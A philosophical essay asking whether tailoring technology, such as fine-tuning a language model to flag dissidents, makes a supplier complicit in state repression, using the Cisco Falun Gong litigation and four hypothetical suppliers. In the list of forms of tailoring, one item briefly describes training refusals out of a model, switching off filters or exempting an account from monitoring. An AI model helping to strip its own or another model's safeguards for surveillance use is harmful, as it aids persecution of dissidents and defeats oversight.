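# Customization as a Test of Complicity in Supplying Technology for Repression

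## The claim about tailored technology

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The issue arises for technology companies when a government agency uses their products to find, follow or silence people because of their politics or religion. The agency is then the principal, the party that commits the wrong, and the company is at most a helper. Companies often reply that they sold the agency the same general-purpose system they sell to banks and schools, and that the agency misused it. Many people think that reply fails once a company has tailored its product to the repressive use.

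Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, made such an accusation when they sued the American network-equipment maker Cisco in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had designed parts of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese police used to identify and torture them. The law professor Harold Hongju Koh, who signed a brief on their side, summarized their case in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cisco's Real Stakes* (2026) as a claim that custom design took the company across the line "from passive supplier to knowing abettor". Cisco has publicly denied customizing anything. Chandler (2008), then its general counsel, told a US Senate subcommittee that the filtering features in its equipment were "off the shelf" and the same in every market. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) because it found no right to sue,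 and no court ever tested the facts.

### The argument and its premises

Written out in steps, the view looks like this:

1. When a supplier sells a general-purpose system, the client's free choice of what to do with it stands between the supplier and the harm.
2. A supplier in that position is not complicit in the harm.
3. A supplier that tailors the system to a wrongful purpose builds the client's choice into its own work, so the choice no longer stands between them.
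4. A supplier that contributes to a wrong with no such choice in between is complicit in it.
5. So the supplier that tailors is complicit where the general supplier is not.

Premise 1 is the companies' defence. Cisco wrote in its reply to the lawsuits that "individuals, companies and countries make their own decisions" about how to run networks. The premise is plausible for dual-use technology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Chandler's example was address blocking, in which an administrator uses the same generic mechanism to keep a virus or pornography off a network as to keep out political news. *Advancing Human-Rights-By-Design In The Dual-Use Technology Industry* makes a similar point about deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it passes and can serve lawful aims or censorship.

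The argument depends more on premise 2, which has less support. Someone else's free choice does not normally excuse a helper who foresaw it. If a man announces that he will stab his neighbour and I hand him a knife, the stabbing is his decision, but I have still helped. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies similar reasoning to software. It argues that developers carry some responsibility because people will foreseeably use civilian AI in armed conflict and in conflicts short of it. Developers can reduce this responsibility by testing for such uses, watermarking their models and monitoring what clients do. The argument does not depend on whether they tailored the technology. The paper is about conflict, not policing, but if its reasoning also applies to policing, premise 2 fails for any supplier that could have foreseen the repression.

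Premise 3 is partly a metaphor. Suppose a company trains a program to flag posts by dissidents. The decision to look for dissidents is now part of the product in a fairly literal sense, but officers still freely decide whether to arrest a particular dissident, hold her without trial and beat her. Causal distance is the number of steps and free choices by other people between a supplier's act and the harm. The Supreme Court had something like this in mind when it described helpers as "one (or more) steps removed from the torturer". Tailoring can remove steps near the supplier, but it leaves those near the victim, which are usually the gravest.

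Premise 4 is too strong. An engineer may adapt a product to a wrongful purpose without knowing what the purpose is, and most people would hesitate to call that engineer complicit. The premise needs a condition about what the supplier knew or wanted.

### What a helper must do and know

Stewart's *Complicity* defines complicity in criminal law as "responsibility for helping". John Gardner's *Complicity and causality* starts from a broader definition, which includes any wrongdoing that consists in association with another's wrong, but goes on to argue that nobody can participate in a wrong without contributing to it causally. Philosophers disagree about that requirement, and it matters for suppliers. On Gardner's account, a system that sat unused in a ministry's storeroom would not make its seller an accomplice, even if the sale was objectionable.

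Lawyers divide the conditions into an act element (*actus reus*), which is what the helper must have done, and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is what the helper must have known or intended. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), which the Supreme Court later reversed, the Ninth Circuit drew both elements from customary international law. It held that the act element requires assistance with a substantial effect on the crime. When Cisco objected that its tools also had lawful uses, the judges cited a war crimes tribunal's remark that even satellite phones can assist crimes and that what matters is the actual effect. They also refused to require that the help be "specifically directed" at the crime, a requirement that would have come close to making tailoring part of the act element.

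American appeals courts have split on what a helper must have known or intended to be liable. Under the knowledge standard, which the Ninth Circuit adopted, a helper is liable if it knew that its acts would assist a crime, or was aware of a substantial likelihood that they would, even if it did not know which crime. Under the purpose standard, which the Second and Fourth Circuits apply, the helper must have meant to assist the wrong. A salesman who knows and deplores what the police will do, but wants the commission, meets the knowledge standard but arguably not the purpose standard. The Supreme Court's reversal was based on the right to sue and did not settle which standard is correct.

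Neither standard mentions customization, and people who wanted the Cisco plaintiffs to win have drawn different conclusions from that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in *Google and Amazon* (2024) that those two companies might be liable for services that the Israeli government reportedly used to track civilians in Gaza. EFF treated knowledge as enough and did not argue that either company had tailored anything. Koh, writing on the Transnational Litigation Blog, conceded that if Cisco sold only off-the-shelf equipment, as it says, the sale probably would not amount to aiding and abetting. Yet the test he cites requires only substantial effect and knowledge. Perhaps an off-the-shelf sale has too little effect to count, or perhaps it is poor evidence of what the seller knew. On either explanation, tailoring matters because it tends to accompany substantial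 effect or knowledge, and either could in principle be present without it.

### Forms of tailoring

Tailoring, or customization, covers any work a supplier does to fit a product or service to one client's purpose. The Ninth Circuit used the word for software, training and messaging. The main forms are technically quite different.

- Configuration often requires no new code. An engineer sets options and may load a watchlist, a table of names, phone numbers, accounts or faces, and the software raises an alert when a new record matches an entry. With faces, the software converts each photograph into a list of numbers and reports a match when two lists are close enough. Whoever sets that threshold also affects how many strangers the police stop by mistake.
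- A new target category changes what a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) can pick out. The engineer either collects and labels examples of the new class and retrains the program, or writes a rule that describes the class. The plaintiffs alleged that the Golden Shield contained a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong believers.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on chosen examples. Each example pairs an input with a desired answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the desired answers become more probable. If the inputs are posts and the answers are a ministry's verdicts on them, the model comes to imitate those verdicts on posts that no official has read.
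- Integration with police databases connects the product to records that the client already holds. Engineers match up fields such as identity numbers, so that one alert also brings up an address, relatives and earlier arrests.
- In a dedicated deployment the supplier sets up a copy of the system, or a separate area of a cloud, for one client. The software inside may be identical to everyone else's. The arrangement can change who reads the logs, who can cut off access and whether the supplier still sees what the client is doing.
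- Removal of a safeguard takes something away. Many language models refuse certain requests because of how their developers trained them, and separate filters block others. A supplier can train the refusals out, switch off a filter for one account or exempt that account from monitoring.
- Training of officers leaves the product as it was and changes what people can do with it. A lesson on search commands is one thing, and a lesson that uses last month's protesters as the exercise is another.
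- Maintenance means repairs, tuning and updates. It continues after the sale, when the supplier has had time to notice how the client uses the system, and an update can carry targets with it. Cisco allegedly put Falun Gong signatures into its regular upgrades.
- Marketing to the use consists of brochures, demonstrations and bids that present the product as a means to the repressive end. It adds no technical capability, though it may win the contract.

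Only some of these fit premise 3 well. A new target category or a fine-tuned model can contain the client's decision about whom to pursue, but separate hosting and server repairs need not. Showing that a company "customized" its product therefore establishes little unless the critic also shows what kind of work it did.

The tailoring may also be done by someone other than the company that built the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's general AI model, whether by fine-tuning it or by adding scaffolding, which is software around a model that extends what it can do. Such developers can raise the risk, even unintentionally, by making the model more capable or by weakening its safety features. A small contractor, or the ministry's own programmers, may therefore have done all the tailoring.

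"Tailored" has a narrower meaning in American copyright law. In a March 2026 ruling on internet providers, the Supreme Court held that a provider shows the intent needed for liability only if it induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored to that infringement" (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). *ISPs Off the Hook*, a note by the law firm Jones Day, explains that a service is tailored in this sense if it is not capable of substantial non-infringing uses. By analogy, a model that a supplier had fine-tuned to spot dissent might not count as tailored if it could still translate letters and summarize reports.

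### Four suppliers

These factors are easier to separate in a hypothetical case. An interior ministry hunts dissidents. Four companies make no arrests themselves but supply the ministry with a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text.

| Supplier | What it provides | Knows the purpose? | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open access, on the terms any customer gets | No; it knows nothing of the ministry | None |
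| B | The same product as A | Yes | None |
| C | A model fine-tuned on posts labelled as dissent | Yes | Fine-tuning |
| D | C's model, hosted separately, with lessons for the officers | Yes | Fine-tuning, dedicated deployment and training |

A and B differ only in what they know. Because B's help is neutral assistance, an ordinary service it would provide to anyone, the argument above implies that B is no more complicit than A. Many readers will already find that hard to accept.

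The important comparison is between B and C, but they may differ in more than tailoring, because fine-tuning may make C's model better at the job. If B's model finds 600 of 1,000 posts critical of the government and C's finds 900, C has contributed more to the search, and someone who blames C more may be reacting to the 300 extra posts rather than to the tailoring. To isolate the tailoring, we have to assume that both models find the same number.

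The table omits the supplier that tailors its product without knowing what it is for. Suppose a client tells C's engineers that it wants a spam filter and sends them posts marked only 0 or 1, in a language none of them reads, and they have no reason to doubt the client. These engineers are more complicit than A if tailoring creates complicity by itself, but not if it matters only as evidence of knowledge, since they tailored the filter without knowing its real purpose.

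Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether tailoring itself matters. If B and C both know the purpose and their models serve it equally well, has C done something worse by fine-tuning, or is C's knowledge just easier to prove? The second is what follows when the ministry needs no tailoring. A capable general model can sort posts by their hostility to the government as soon as an official types the request, unless a safeguard stops it. The ministry then adapts the model itself with a sentence or two of instructions, so B is not complicit under this argument, even though it knew as much as C did.

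## Philosophical accounts of complicity

Philosophers disagree about whether helpers become complicit through what they contribute to a wrong or through what they intend. Most of their examples involve burglars, assassins and aid workers, so applying their views to the four suppliers takes some interpretation. All four supply a language model to a ministry that hunts dissidents. A does so unknowingly and B knowingly. C also fine-tunes the model for the hunt, and D does all this and provides separate hosting and lessons for the officers.

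### Blame as a matter of degree

The most detailed account is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. They set a low threshold for complicity. A helper is complicit if its contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, and if it knows both that it is contributing and that what it contributes to is wrong. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge. The helper need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. In one of their examples, you give Sam a match, knowing that Sam will use it to kill someone. You are complicit even though you meant only to hand over a match.

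A match is about as general-purpose as a product can be, so B is plainly over the threshold. A is not, unless it could and should have found out what the ministry was doing. A helper who is over the threshold has not necessarily acted wrongly overall. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the account to fertility clinics that promote unproven treatments. It explains that a complicit person is blameworthy *pro tanto*, or as far as that consideration goes, so the person needs to justify their conduct and may be able to do so.

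Above the threshold, blame comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin make it a function of how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the principal's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function out as an equation:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act, BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is the contribution, and SP is the shared purpose. RF, the responsibility factor, combines voluntariness with the two kinds of knowledge and is zero if any of the three is missing. To score the suppliers, the badness of the hunt is set at 10, responsibility and contribution range from 0 to 1, and all four companies are assumed to want only the money. The contribution figures are invented.

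| Supplier | Responsibility (RF) | Badness (BF) | Contribution (CF) | Shared purpose (SP) | Blame (CB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 7 |

Knowledge raises the score above zero, and tailoring raises it further by increasing the contribution. Other factors can raise it just as much. If B's owners hated the dissidents and wanted them caught, a shared-purpose value of 3 would bring B's score to 6, above C's. The engineers who innocently build what they take to be a spam filter score zero however closely they fit it to the ministry's needs, because their responsibility factor is zero. Oddly, the equation never multiplies shared purpose by badness, so wanting a theft to succeed could add as much blame as wanting a massacre to succeed. The ranking of B, C and D in the table does not depend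 on the shared-purpose term.

How much tailoring adds depends on what goes into the contribution factor. The largest part of that factor is probably Lepora and Goodin's "centrality." To measure it, they consider all the ways the wrong could come about, weight each by its probability, and find the share in which the contribution would be necessary. If the ministry has four equally likely ways of running its hunt and needs B's model in only one, B's centrality is a quarter. A fine-tuned model is often harder to replace, so C's may be necessary in three of the four. But if only one company sells a capable enough general model, and any contractor could do the fine-tuning in an afternoon, the general supplier is more central.

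Two other ingredients, proximity and irreversibility, are also only loosely related to tailoring. A contribution is less proximate the more chance events and choices remain before the wrong occurs, so D's lessons to the officers who will run the searches count for more than an early sale. Irreversibility depends on whether a contribution locks in what follows. A supplier can switch off a custom model it hosts, but it cannot take back an ordinary model it has released for anyone to download.

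If B's and C's models find the same number of dissidents and would be equally easy to replace, B and C differ mainly in their relation to the plan. Lepora and Goodin distinguish plan-makers, who help to design the wrong, from plan-takers, who follow a design that others give them. They also give weight to responsiveness, the extent to which a helper tracks what the others are doing and adjusts to it. C is a plan-taker if the ministry chose the labels, but C's engineers compare the model's answers with the ministry's verdicts and retrain it where the two differ. That might raise C's contribution from 0.3 to 0.35, and its score from 3 to 3.5. On this account, tailoring carries a little weight of its own even without its usual effects, though much less than knowledge does.

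*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* takes a more severe view, classing consultants who customize and install a biometric database, so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, as co-principals. A co-principal carries out part of the wrong itself and so is more than complicit. In *On complicity and compromise*, a short précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) add that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome. If that is right, tailoring technology can make a supplier a co-principal.

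The book's own example of a scientist who helps to build a nuclear bomb, purely for pay and to someone else's specification, suggests the opposite. Lepora and Goodin call that scientist complicit, and C's engineers have much the same job. I suspect the answer depends on which wrong we mean. If it is the tracking of innocent people, a consultant who sets up the tracking arguably does part of it, but the consultant does none of what the police do to the people they catch.

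### Taking part and making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz denies that complicity requires making a causal difference. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, describes the common-sense assumption that I am accountable for a harm only if what I did made a difference to it. This assumption creates a problem in large groups, where everyone can truthfully say that they made no difference. Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) opens with such cases, including a person who helps to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system.

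Kutz's solution is the participatory intention, which *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes as an individual's intention with collective content: I intend to do my part in what we are doing. Anyone who acts on such an intention is accountable for the collective wrong, however small their part.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, applies a similar idea to criminal accomplices. Someone gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks, but it does not, and the burglary goes as it would have anyway. Kutz still counts the giver as an accomplice, because the tools might have made a difference. His main example is the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after September 2001 arguing that the laws against torture did not protect certain detainees. He holds the lawyers complicit, even though he thinks that many of the abuses would probably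 have happened without the memoranda and that the lawyers mostly eased a policy others had made. The memoranda were very much custom work, since they had little use except to clear the way for the interrogations.

Of all these accounts, this one seems to give tailoring the most weight. B's staff intend to sell access to a model and need not think of themselves as contributing to a hunt. C's engineers set out to make the ministry's search work, which looks much more like taking part. Intention is still what matters, and an engineer could fine-tune the model while thinking only about getting paid. But taking part in another's project normally involves fitting one's own work to it.

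Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates participating in a project with contributing to it. If I give a Boy Scout money for his troop's project, I have contributed to it without joining the Scouts. The objection seems right to me about B. A company that knowingly sells the ministry its search tool has contributed to the search from outside, and it would be strange if staying outside were enough to clear it of complicity.

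Pauer-Studer offers an alternative that does not rely on participatory intentions. On this account, a person can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles that define the institution whose practices they take part in. Nobody at B has such a role, but an instructor whom D stations at the ministry might have one if the job existed only because the ministry hunts dissidents.

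In *Complicity and causality*, John Gardner takes the opposite view to Kutz on causation. He argues that principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, and that accomplices make theirs through what principals do. If I pay a hitman to kill someone, he is the killer and I am not, but I have still caused him to kill. He was free to change his mind, but that no more alters what I caused than a possible change in the wind alters the fact that I threw a ball. The companies argue that the client's free choice separates them from the harm. On Gardner's account, that choice means the supplier may be an accomplice rather than a principal, but it does not clear the supplier of wrongdoing.

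Bazargan-Forward (2017) goes further in *Complicity*. He compares someone who asks a friend to kill an enemy, with a 60 per cent chance that the friend will do it, to someone who builds a machine with the same chance of killing the enemy. Both succeed, and he sees no difference in the basis of their liability. The philosopher Blomberg likewise argues that having a free agent act in between does not in itself reduce blame. In both examples, however, the person at the start wants the victim dead, whereas B does not want anyone arrested. The examples show that a free choice in between is not enough to excuse a helper, but they do not show that B is as guilty as the ministry.

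Gardner and Kutz also disagree about help that goes unused. If the ministry only kept C's model in reserve, Kutz would consider C complicit and Gardner would not. They differ much less over help that the wrongdoer uses but could have done without. Gardner thinks that someone who lends tools to a burglar is complicit if the tools helped, even if the burglar would have got in without them. He also rejects an arms dealer's excuse that someone else would have made the sale. The dealer must answer for his own deals, and can cite the deals he prevented only if he dealt in order to prevent them. On this view, B could not excuse itself by pointing to a rival with an identical model unless it made the sale to keep the ministry away from a worse supplier. Lepora and Goodin are more lenient, because they think a ready substitute lowers B's centrality and therefore its blame.

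None of this makes tailoring a condition of complicity, though tailoring may affect the kind of complicity. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, insists that accomplices contribute in causally different ways, which a single notion of causing the harm would miss. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, prefers a single scale for these contributions. He gives the example of a gun trader, who resembles supplier B. She knows that the buyer wants a gun to kill someone and sells it anyway, though she does not particularly want the victim to die. Under English law, she is guilty of murder as a secondary party.

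Kaiserman thinks she should instead be guilty of a separate crime of contributing to a death, with responsibility proportional to her causal contribution. He criticizes present law for ignoring degrees of contribution, and cites a 1925 Alabama case under which someone who brings a bootlegger lunch so that he can keep working is guilty of making the liquor. The lunch is not a tailored product, and it would count for very little on Kaiserman's scale. Fine-tuning would count for more than plain access only to the extent that it did more to bring about the harm.

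### Enabling and facilitating

Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, also holds that a person becomes an accomplice only through a contributing act, and classifies such acts by how they help the wrongdoer. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates two of the kinds with an assassination. Selling the assassin a rifle enables the killing, while advising on the best place to shoot from facilitates it.

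The rifle is a standard product, while the advice fits one particular crime. In ordinary speech, enabling something makes it possible, while facilitating it only makes it easier, so the general supplier seems to have made the more important contribution. The same can be true of language models. If the ministry could not read ten million posts without B's model, B enables the search, and a contractor who later tunes the model to miss fewer relevant posts facilitates it. Anyone who thinks that tailoring always makes a supplier worse has to explain why the adviser is worse than the rifle seller. Perhaps he is, because the advice shows more commitment to the killing, but that is a claim about his attitude rather than his contribution.

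Both examples raise the question of substitutes again, since another dealer might have sold the rifle and the assassin might have found a good spot alone. The reviewer thinks Mellema's treatment of this question is sensible but not deep, and objects more strongly to his assumption that complicity is always blameworthy. That assumption leaves out people such as undercover police officers, who contribute to wrongs to prevent worse ones. It is convenient for A because it implies that a blamelessly ignorant supplier cannot be an accomplice.

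### The Catholic doctrine of cooperation

Catholic moral theology distinguishes between formal and material cooperation with wrongdoers, in terms it developed largely for servants, tradesmen and, later, hospital staff. In formal cooperation, the helper intends the wrong, which is never permissible. In material cooperation, the helper foresees the wrong but intends something else, such as earning a wage. This can be permissible if the helper has a serious enough reason.

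Material cooperation is immediate if the helper carries out part of the wrongful act, as when a guard holds a prisoner down while another beats him. It is mediate if the helper supplies something that the wrongdoer uses, as when an electrician wires the police station. Mediate cooperation may be proximate or remote, depending on the causal distance between the help and the wrong. The closer the help and the graver the wrong, the stronger the helper's reason for cooperating has to be. Many theologians treat immediate cooperation in a grave wrong as no better than formal cooperation.

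B's sale is mediate material cooperation. B therefore needs a good reason to sell, and ordinary profit is a poor reason when the wrong is persecuting dissidents. A also cooperates materially, but is not to blame because A does so unknowingly.

C is harder to place because it may involve what theologians call implicit formal cooperation, in which a helper denies intending the wrong but its act has no sensible description apart from the wrong. Of the ideas in these accounts, this is the closest to the popular view of tailoring. One way to apply it is to ask whether the supplier's work would still be useful if the ministry stopped hunting dissidents. Plain access to a language model would be, because the ministry also writes letters and budgets. So would separate hosting, which banks also buy. A model fine-tuned to reproduce the ministry's verdicts on who is a dissident would have almost no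 use, and neither would a lesson that uses last month's protesters as the exercise. By this test, only some tailoring is formal cooperation, even within D's single contract.

The weak point is the phrase "sensible description". C's engineers can truthfully say that they were reducing the error rate on a labelled dataset, and engineers do talk that way. We can reply that this description is evasive when they know what the labels mean, but then our objection depends largely on their knowledge. The category can also include a general product. If I hand a match to a man who has just poured petrol around an occupied house, I can hardly give a sensible description of what I am doing without mentioning the fire, even though I have not customized the match.

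### When generality excuses

B's defence that its product is general has had little success so far. Grimmelmann and Widder examine that defence in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, using generative AI as their case. They find it intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a product's other uses should override the fact that some uses are harmful. They argue that the defence is persuasive in some circumstances but not others, and identify six factors that explain the difference. If they are right, a company needs to do more than call its model general-purpose to defend itself.

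An older model works out a similar idea for software. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, start from a scheme by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who pictures a harmful outcome as the product of a network of agents and passes responsibility backwards from the outcome to each of them. In Floridi's scheme it stops at the inputs, so whoever made the tools bears none. Wolf and colleagues call this the Fixed History model. They add a Chained History model, in which responsibility can pass through the software to its developers. Five features help to decide which model suits a case:

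- Closeness to the hardware favours the Fixed model. A program that drives a printer does the same thing whatever the page says.
- Risk favours the Chained model, especially with AI that goes on learning after its release.
- Sensitive data also favour the Chained model.
- Control over future users, or knowledge of who they will be, favours the Fixed model.
- General-purpose software favours the Fixed model, and special-purpose software the Chained one.

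Only the last of these is about generality, and Wolf and colleagues say that no feature automatically takes priority. A language model that reads citizens' posts is far from the hardware, risky and full of sensitive data, so three features point towards B being responsible, regardless of how general the product is. Their idea of a special purpose is also broader than tailoring to a client. They count face recognition as special-purpose because it always attaches an identity to a face, even though it can be used to sort holiday photographs or pick out suspects at a border. The maker of a general product can also become responsible because of how the product is used. They think the maker of paints and brushes is not to blame for a racist sign, but that a spray paint's maker would acquire some responsibility if the paint proved especially good for large-scale graffiti and the maker did nothing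 to discourage that use.

Under the fourth feature, C and D should, strangely, bear less responsibility than a company that sells to strangers, because they know exactly who their user is. The reasoning is that a developer who controls the audience can keep dangerous software away from people who would misuse it. The paper's example is a professor who shows a hacking technique only to a class of security professionals. This reasoning fails when the known user is the one who would misuse the software. The paper partly concedes this by faulting Facebook for handing sensitive data to Cambridge Analytica, a business partner that it should have known well. It also cites the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics as forbidding developers to knowingly build software for users who intend to harm society. Once this feature takes the user's intentions into account, knowledge of the ministry's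 plans counts against B, C and D alike.

The accounts agree about B and C more than the disputes among their proponents suggest. All of them can hold C responsible, and only Kutz's gives B a reasonable chance of avoiding responsibility when C does not. The popular view that tailoring separates innocent from complicit suppliers therefore needs something like his emphasis on participation. On the other accounts, there is already a case against B, and tailoring makes that case more serious, changes its category or makes no difference.

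| Account | A: general, unaware | B: general, aware | C: fine-tuned | D: fine-tuned, hosted, with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepora and Goodin | Not complicit, unless it should have known | Complicit | Complicit, usually more than B | More than C; perhaps a co-principal |
| Kutz | Not complicit | Doubtful | Probably complicit | Complicit |
| Gardner | Contributes, but may have an excuse | Complicit if its help has an effect | Same as B | Same as B |
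| Mellema | Not complicit if blameless | Complicit, probably by enabling | Complicit, by enabling or facilitating | Same as C |
| Catholic doctrine | Material cooperation without blame | Material cooperation; needs a serious reason | Arguably implicit formal cooperation | Same as C; the lessons strengthen the case |
| Wolf and colleagues, with the rule on known users corrected | May share responsibility | Likely to share responsibility | More likely than B | Same as C |

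## Does tailoring create complicity or only reveal knowledge?

Supplier B sells the ministry the same language model it sells to everyone, knowing that the ministry will use it to hunt dissidents. Supplier C knows just as much and fine-tunes its model for that purpose. Most people think worse of C, and there are at least three possible reasons.

- On the evidence view, tailoring matters only because it shows what a supplier knew. B is as complicit as C, though B's knowledge may be harder to prove.
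- On the intention view, a supplier that builds to a client's specification has to adopt the client's end as a guide to its own work. This makes C complicit in a way that B is not.
- On the causal view, a custom part is harder to replace than a standard one and has no innocent use, so C contributes more to the wrong.

People often conflate knowledge, purpose and contribution. Terri Marsh's *Appellants’ Opening Brief*, which she filed for the Falun Gong followers who sued Cisco, draws on all three. She alleges that Chinese officials told Western companies what they wanted the surveillance system for, that Cisco committed itself to those aims to win the contracts, and that China could not have built the system alone. She also argues that neutral assistance is enough for liability if it has a substantial effect on the crime. If that is right, she would not need to show that Cisco customized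 anything. A lawyer has good reason to plead every available theory, but the theories lead to different results when the facts change.

### Tailoring as evidence

A hypothetical example shows how tailoring can be strong evidence and still a poor test. Suppose that 100 companies sell to repressive ministries, and 20 of them know what their client is doing. Of those 20, 12 tailor their products. Of the 80 that do not know, only 4 tailor theirs, perhaps because the client lied to them. If all we learn about a company is that it tailored its product, we should be 75 per cent confident that it knew (12 out of 16). If all we learn is that it did not, we should be less than 10 per cent confident that it knew (8 out of 84).

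If we treated tailoring as the test of complicity, however, we would condemn the 4 companies that knew nothing and clear 8 that knew. Tailoring also loses its value as evidence once we have better evidence. If an email shows that B's sales director had read the ministry's plans, the fact that the product was standard no longer matters for deciding whether B knew.

The evidence view depends on a further claim, that knowingly helping is enough for complicity. An example from the philosopher Philippa Foot supports this claim. In her view, a merchant who sells food he knows is poisonous, just to make money, is morally no better than a gravedigger who kills people to get business. The merchant has not adapted his food to anyone. But the example is less useful against B than it looks, because the food kills without anyone else's decision, while the ministry's officers have to decide to arrest people.

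### The man at the pump

The intention view starts from how a specification shapes the supplier's work. C's contract contains the ministry's labels and, say, a required accuracy of 90 per cent, so C's engineers have to work out how to find dissidents, which B's engineers never do. C's engineers may dislike this task and want only their salaries, but the ministry's goal determines what counts as success in their work.

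They might reply that they are just doing their jobs. Anscombe (1957) examined that reply in *Intention* through a man who pumps water into the cistern of a house. He finds out that someone has poisoned the spring to kill the people in the house, and he carries on pumping.

Anscombe identifies what a person does intentionally by asking him "Why?" Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that this question is a request for the person's reason for acting, and that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, someone typing a handout may also be making the computer crash. If he does not know about the crash, only the typing is intentional.

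The man at the pump does know about the poison. Narboux (2020), in *Anscombe’s Account of Voluntary Action in Intention*, discusses two answers the man might give when asked why he supplied poisoned water. If he was glad to help kill the inhabitants, he poisoned them intentionally. If he did not care about the poison, wanted his pay and was doing his usual job, Anscombe holds that he poisoned them voluntarily but not intentionally. Narboux explains that supplying poisoned water is not part of the man's usual job, so we cannot say he did it to earn his pay, which was a reason only to pump.

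B is in much the same position. The ministry pays for access whatever its officers type, so the money gives B a reason to provide access but not to find dissidents. But the ministry pays C specifically to make the model pick out dissidents. C's engineers may do that for the money, but they still do it intentionally, just as a hired killer intends to kill. B can therefore point to its usual job to show that it does not intend the search, but C cannot, even if it does nothing but fine-tune models all year.

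Anscombe also thought the man's story had to fit the rest of what he did. If he calls away an inhabitant who is about to notice something odd about the spring, he needs a reason other than keeping the poison secret. The more such things he does, the less we should believe he was only pumping. Tailoring could likewise be evidence of what a supplier intends as well as what it knows.

C's engineers might tell themselves that they are only reducing an error rate. As Narboux notes, Anscombe rejected the idea that people can settle what they intend by making a little speech to themselves. Speaks raises a related difficulty for Anscombe's own account: a self-deceived person can act intentionally while being wrong about why. So even a sincere engineer could be mistaken about why they are doing the work.

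None of this clears B of blame. On Anscombe's account, the man who does not care about the poison is still a murderer if the inhabitants die. Stuchlik, in an article on her view of murder, compares such cases to a man who burns down a house for the insurance money without caring whether anyone is inside. His disregard for life can be as bad as an intention to kill.

Intention changes which defences are available. Stuchlik describes a driver who is rushing a bomb out of town when a policeman jumps onto his car. The driver swerves to shake him off, knowing that this may kill him, and the policeman dies. Nobody would call the driver a murderer, because so much was at stake and he did not aim at the death. For Anscombe, intentionally killing an innocent person is murder whatever the benefit. Her principle covers only killing. If we extend it by analogy, B might defend its sale by pointing to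 the good that the ministry does with the model, but C could not defend the fine-tuning in that way if finding dissidents for the police is itself a serious wrong.

### Identification without arrest

C may answer that finding people is not a serious wrong, and that it never intended anyone's arrest. It would earn the same fee if the officers read the list of names and arrested no one. Whether C can intend to find people without intending their arrest depends on how one resolves what philosophers call the problem of closeness.

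The problem comes from the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits people to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would forbid causing the same harm as a means to that end (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). Pruss (2020) gives the example of craniotomy, in which a surgeon crushes a fetus's skull to get it through the birth canal. Strictly speaking, the surgeon intends only to make the head smaller, but crushing a skull is so close to killing that the distinction seems morally irrelevant. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, opens with a Talmudic saying that you cannot cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) warns that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if people intend only what their plans strictly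 require.

Identifying a dissident is not as close to arresting her as crushing a skull is to killing, because an officer must still decide whether to arrest her. How close it is depends on what officers usually do with the ministry's list. If they arrest nearly everyone on it, C's distinction between identifying and arresting looks a lot like the surgeon's distinction between crushing the skull and killing. If they use it to decide whose letters to open, identifying her is less close to arresting her.

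The contract can also settle what C intended. If the ministry pays C a bonus for each arrest, C has a reason to bring about arrests. Marsh alleges something less explicit about Cisco, namely that it connected databases on Falun Gong followers to detention centres and that its technology supplied information on detainees for interrogation and torture sessions. A company that knowingly built such a connection could hardly claim that it intended only to identify people.

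*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) proposes a version of the doctrine that does not depend on whether C intends the arrests. It counts against any choice in which someone directly intends to affect a person in a way that will bring harm, even if they do not intend the harm itself. The surgeon directly intends to do something to the fetus's head. C directly intends its model to single out certain people, which will harm them, whereas B has no intentions about those people. This may be the best argument for treating C differently from B, because it does not require C to want anyone in prison.

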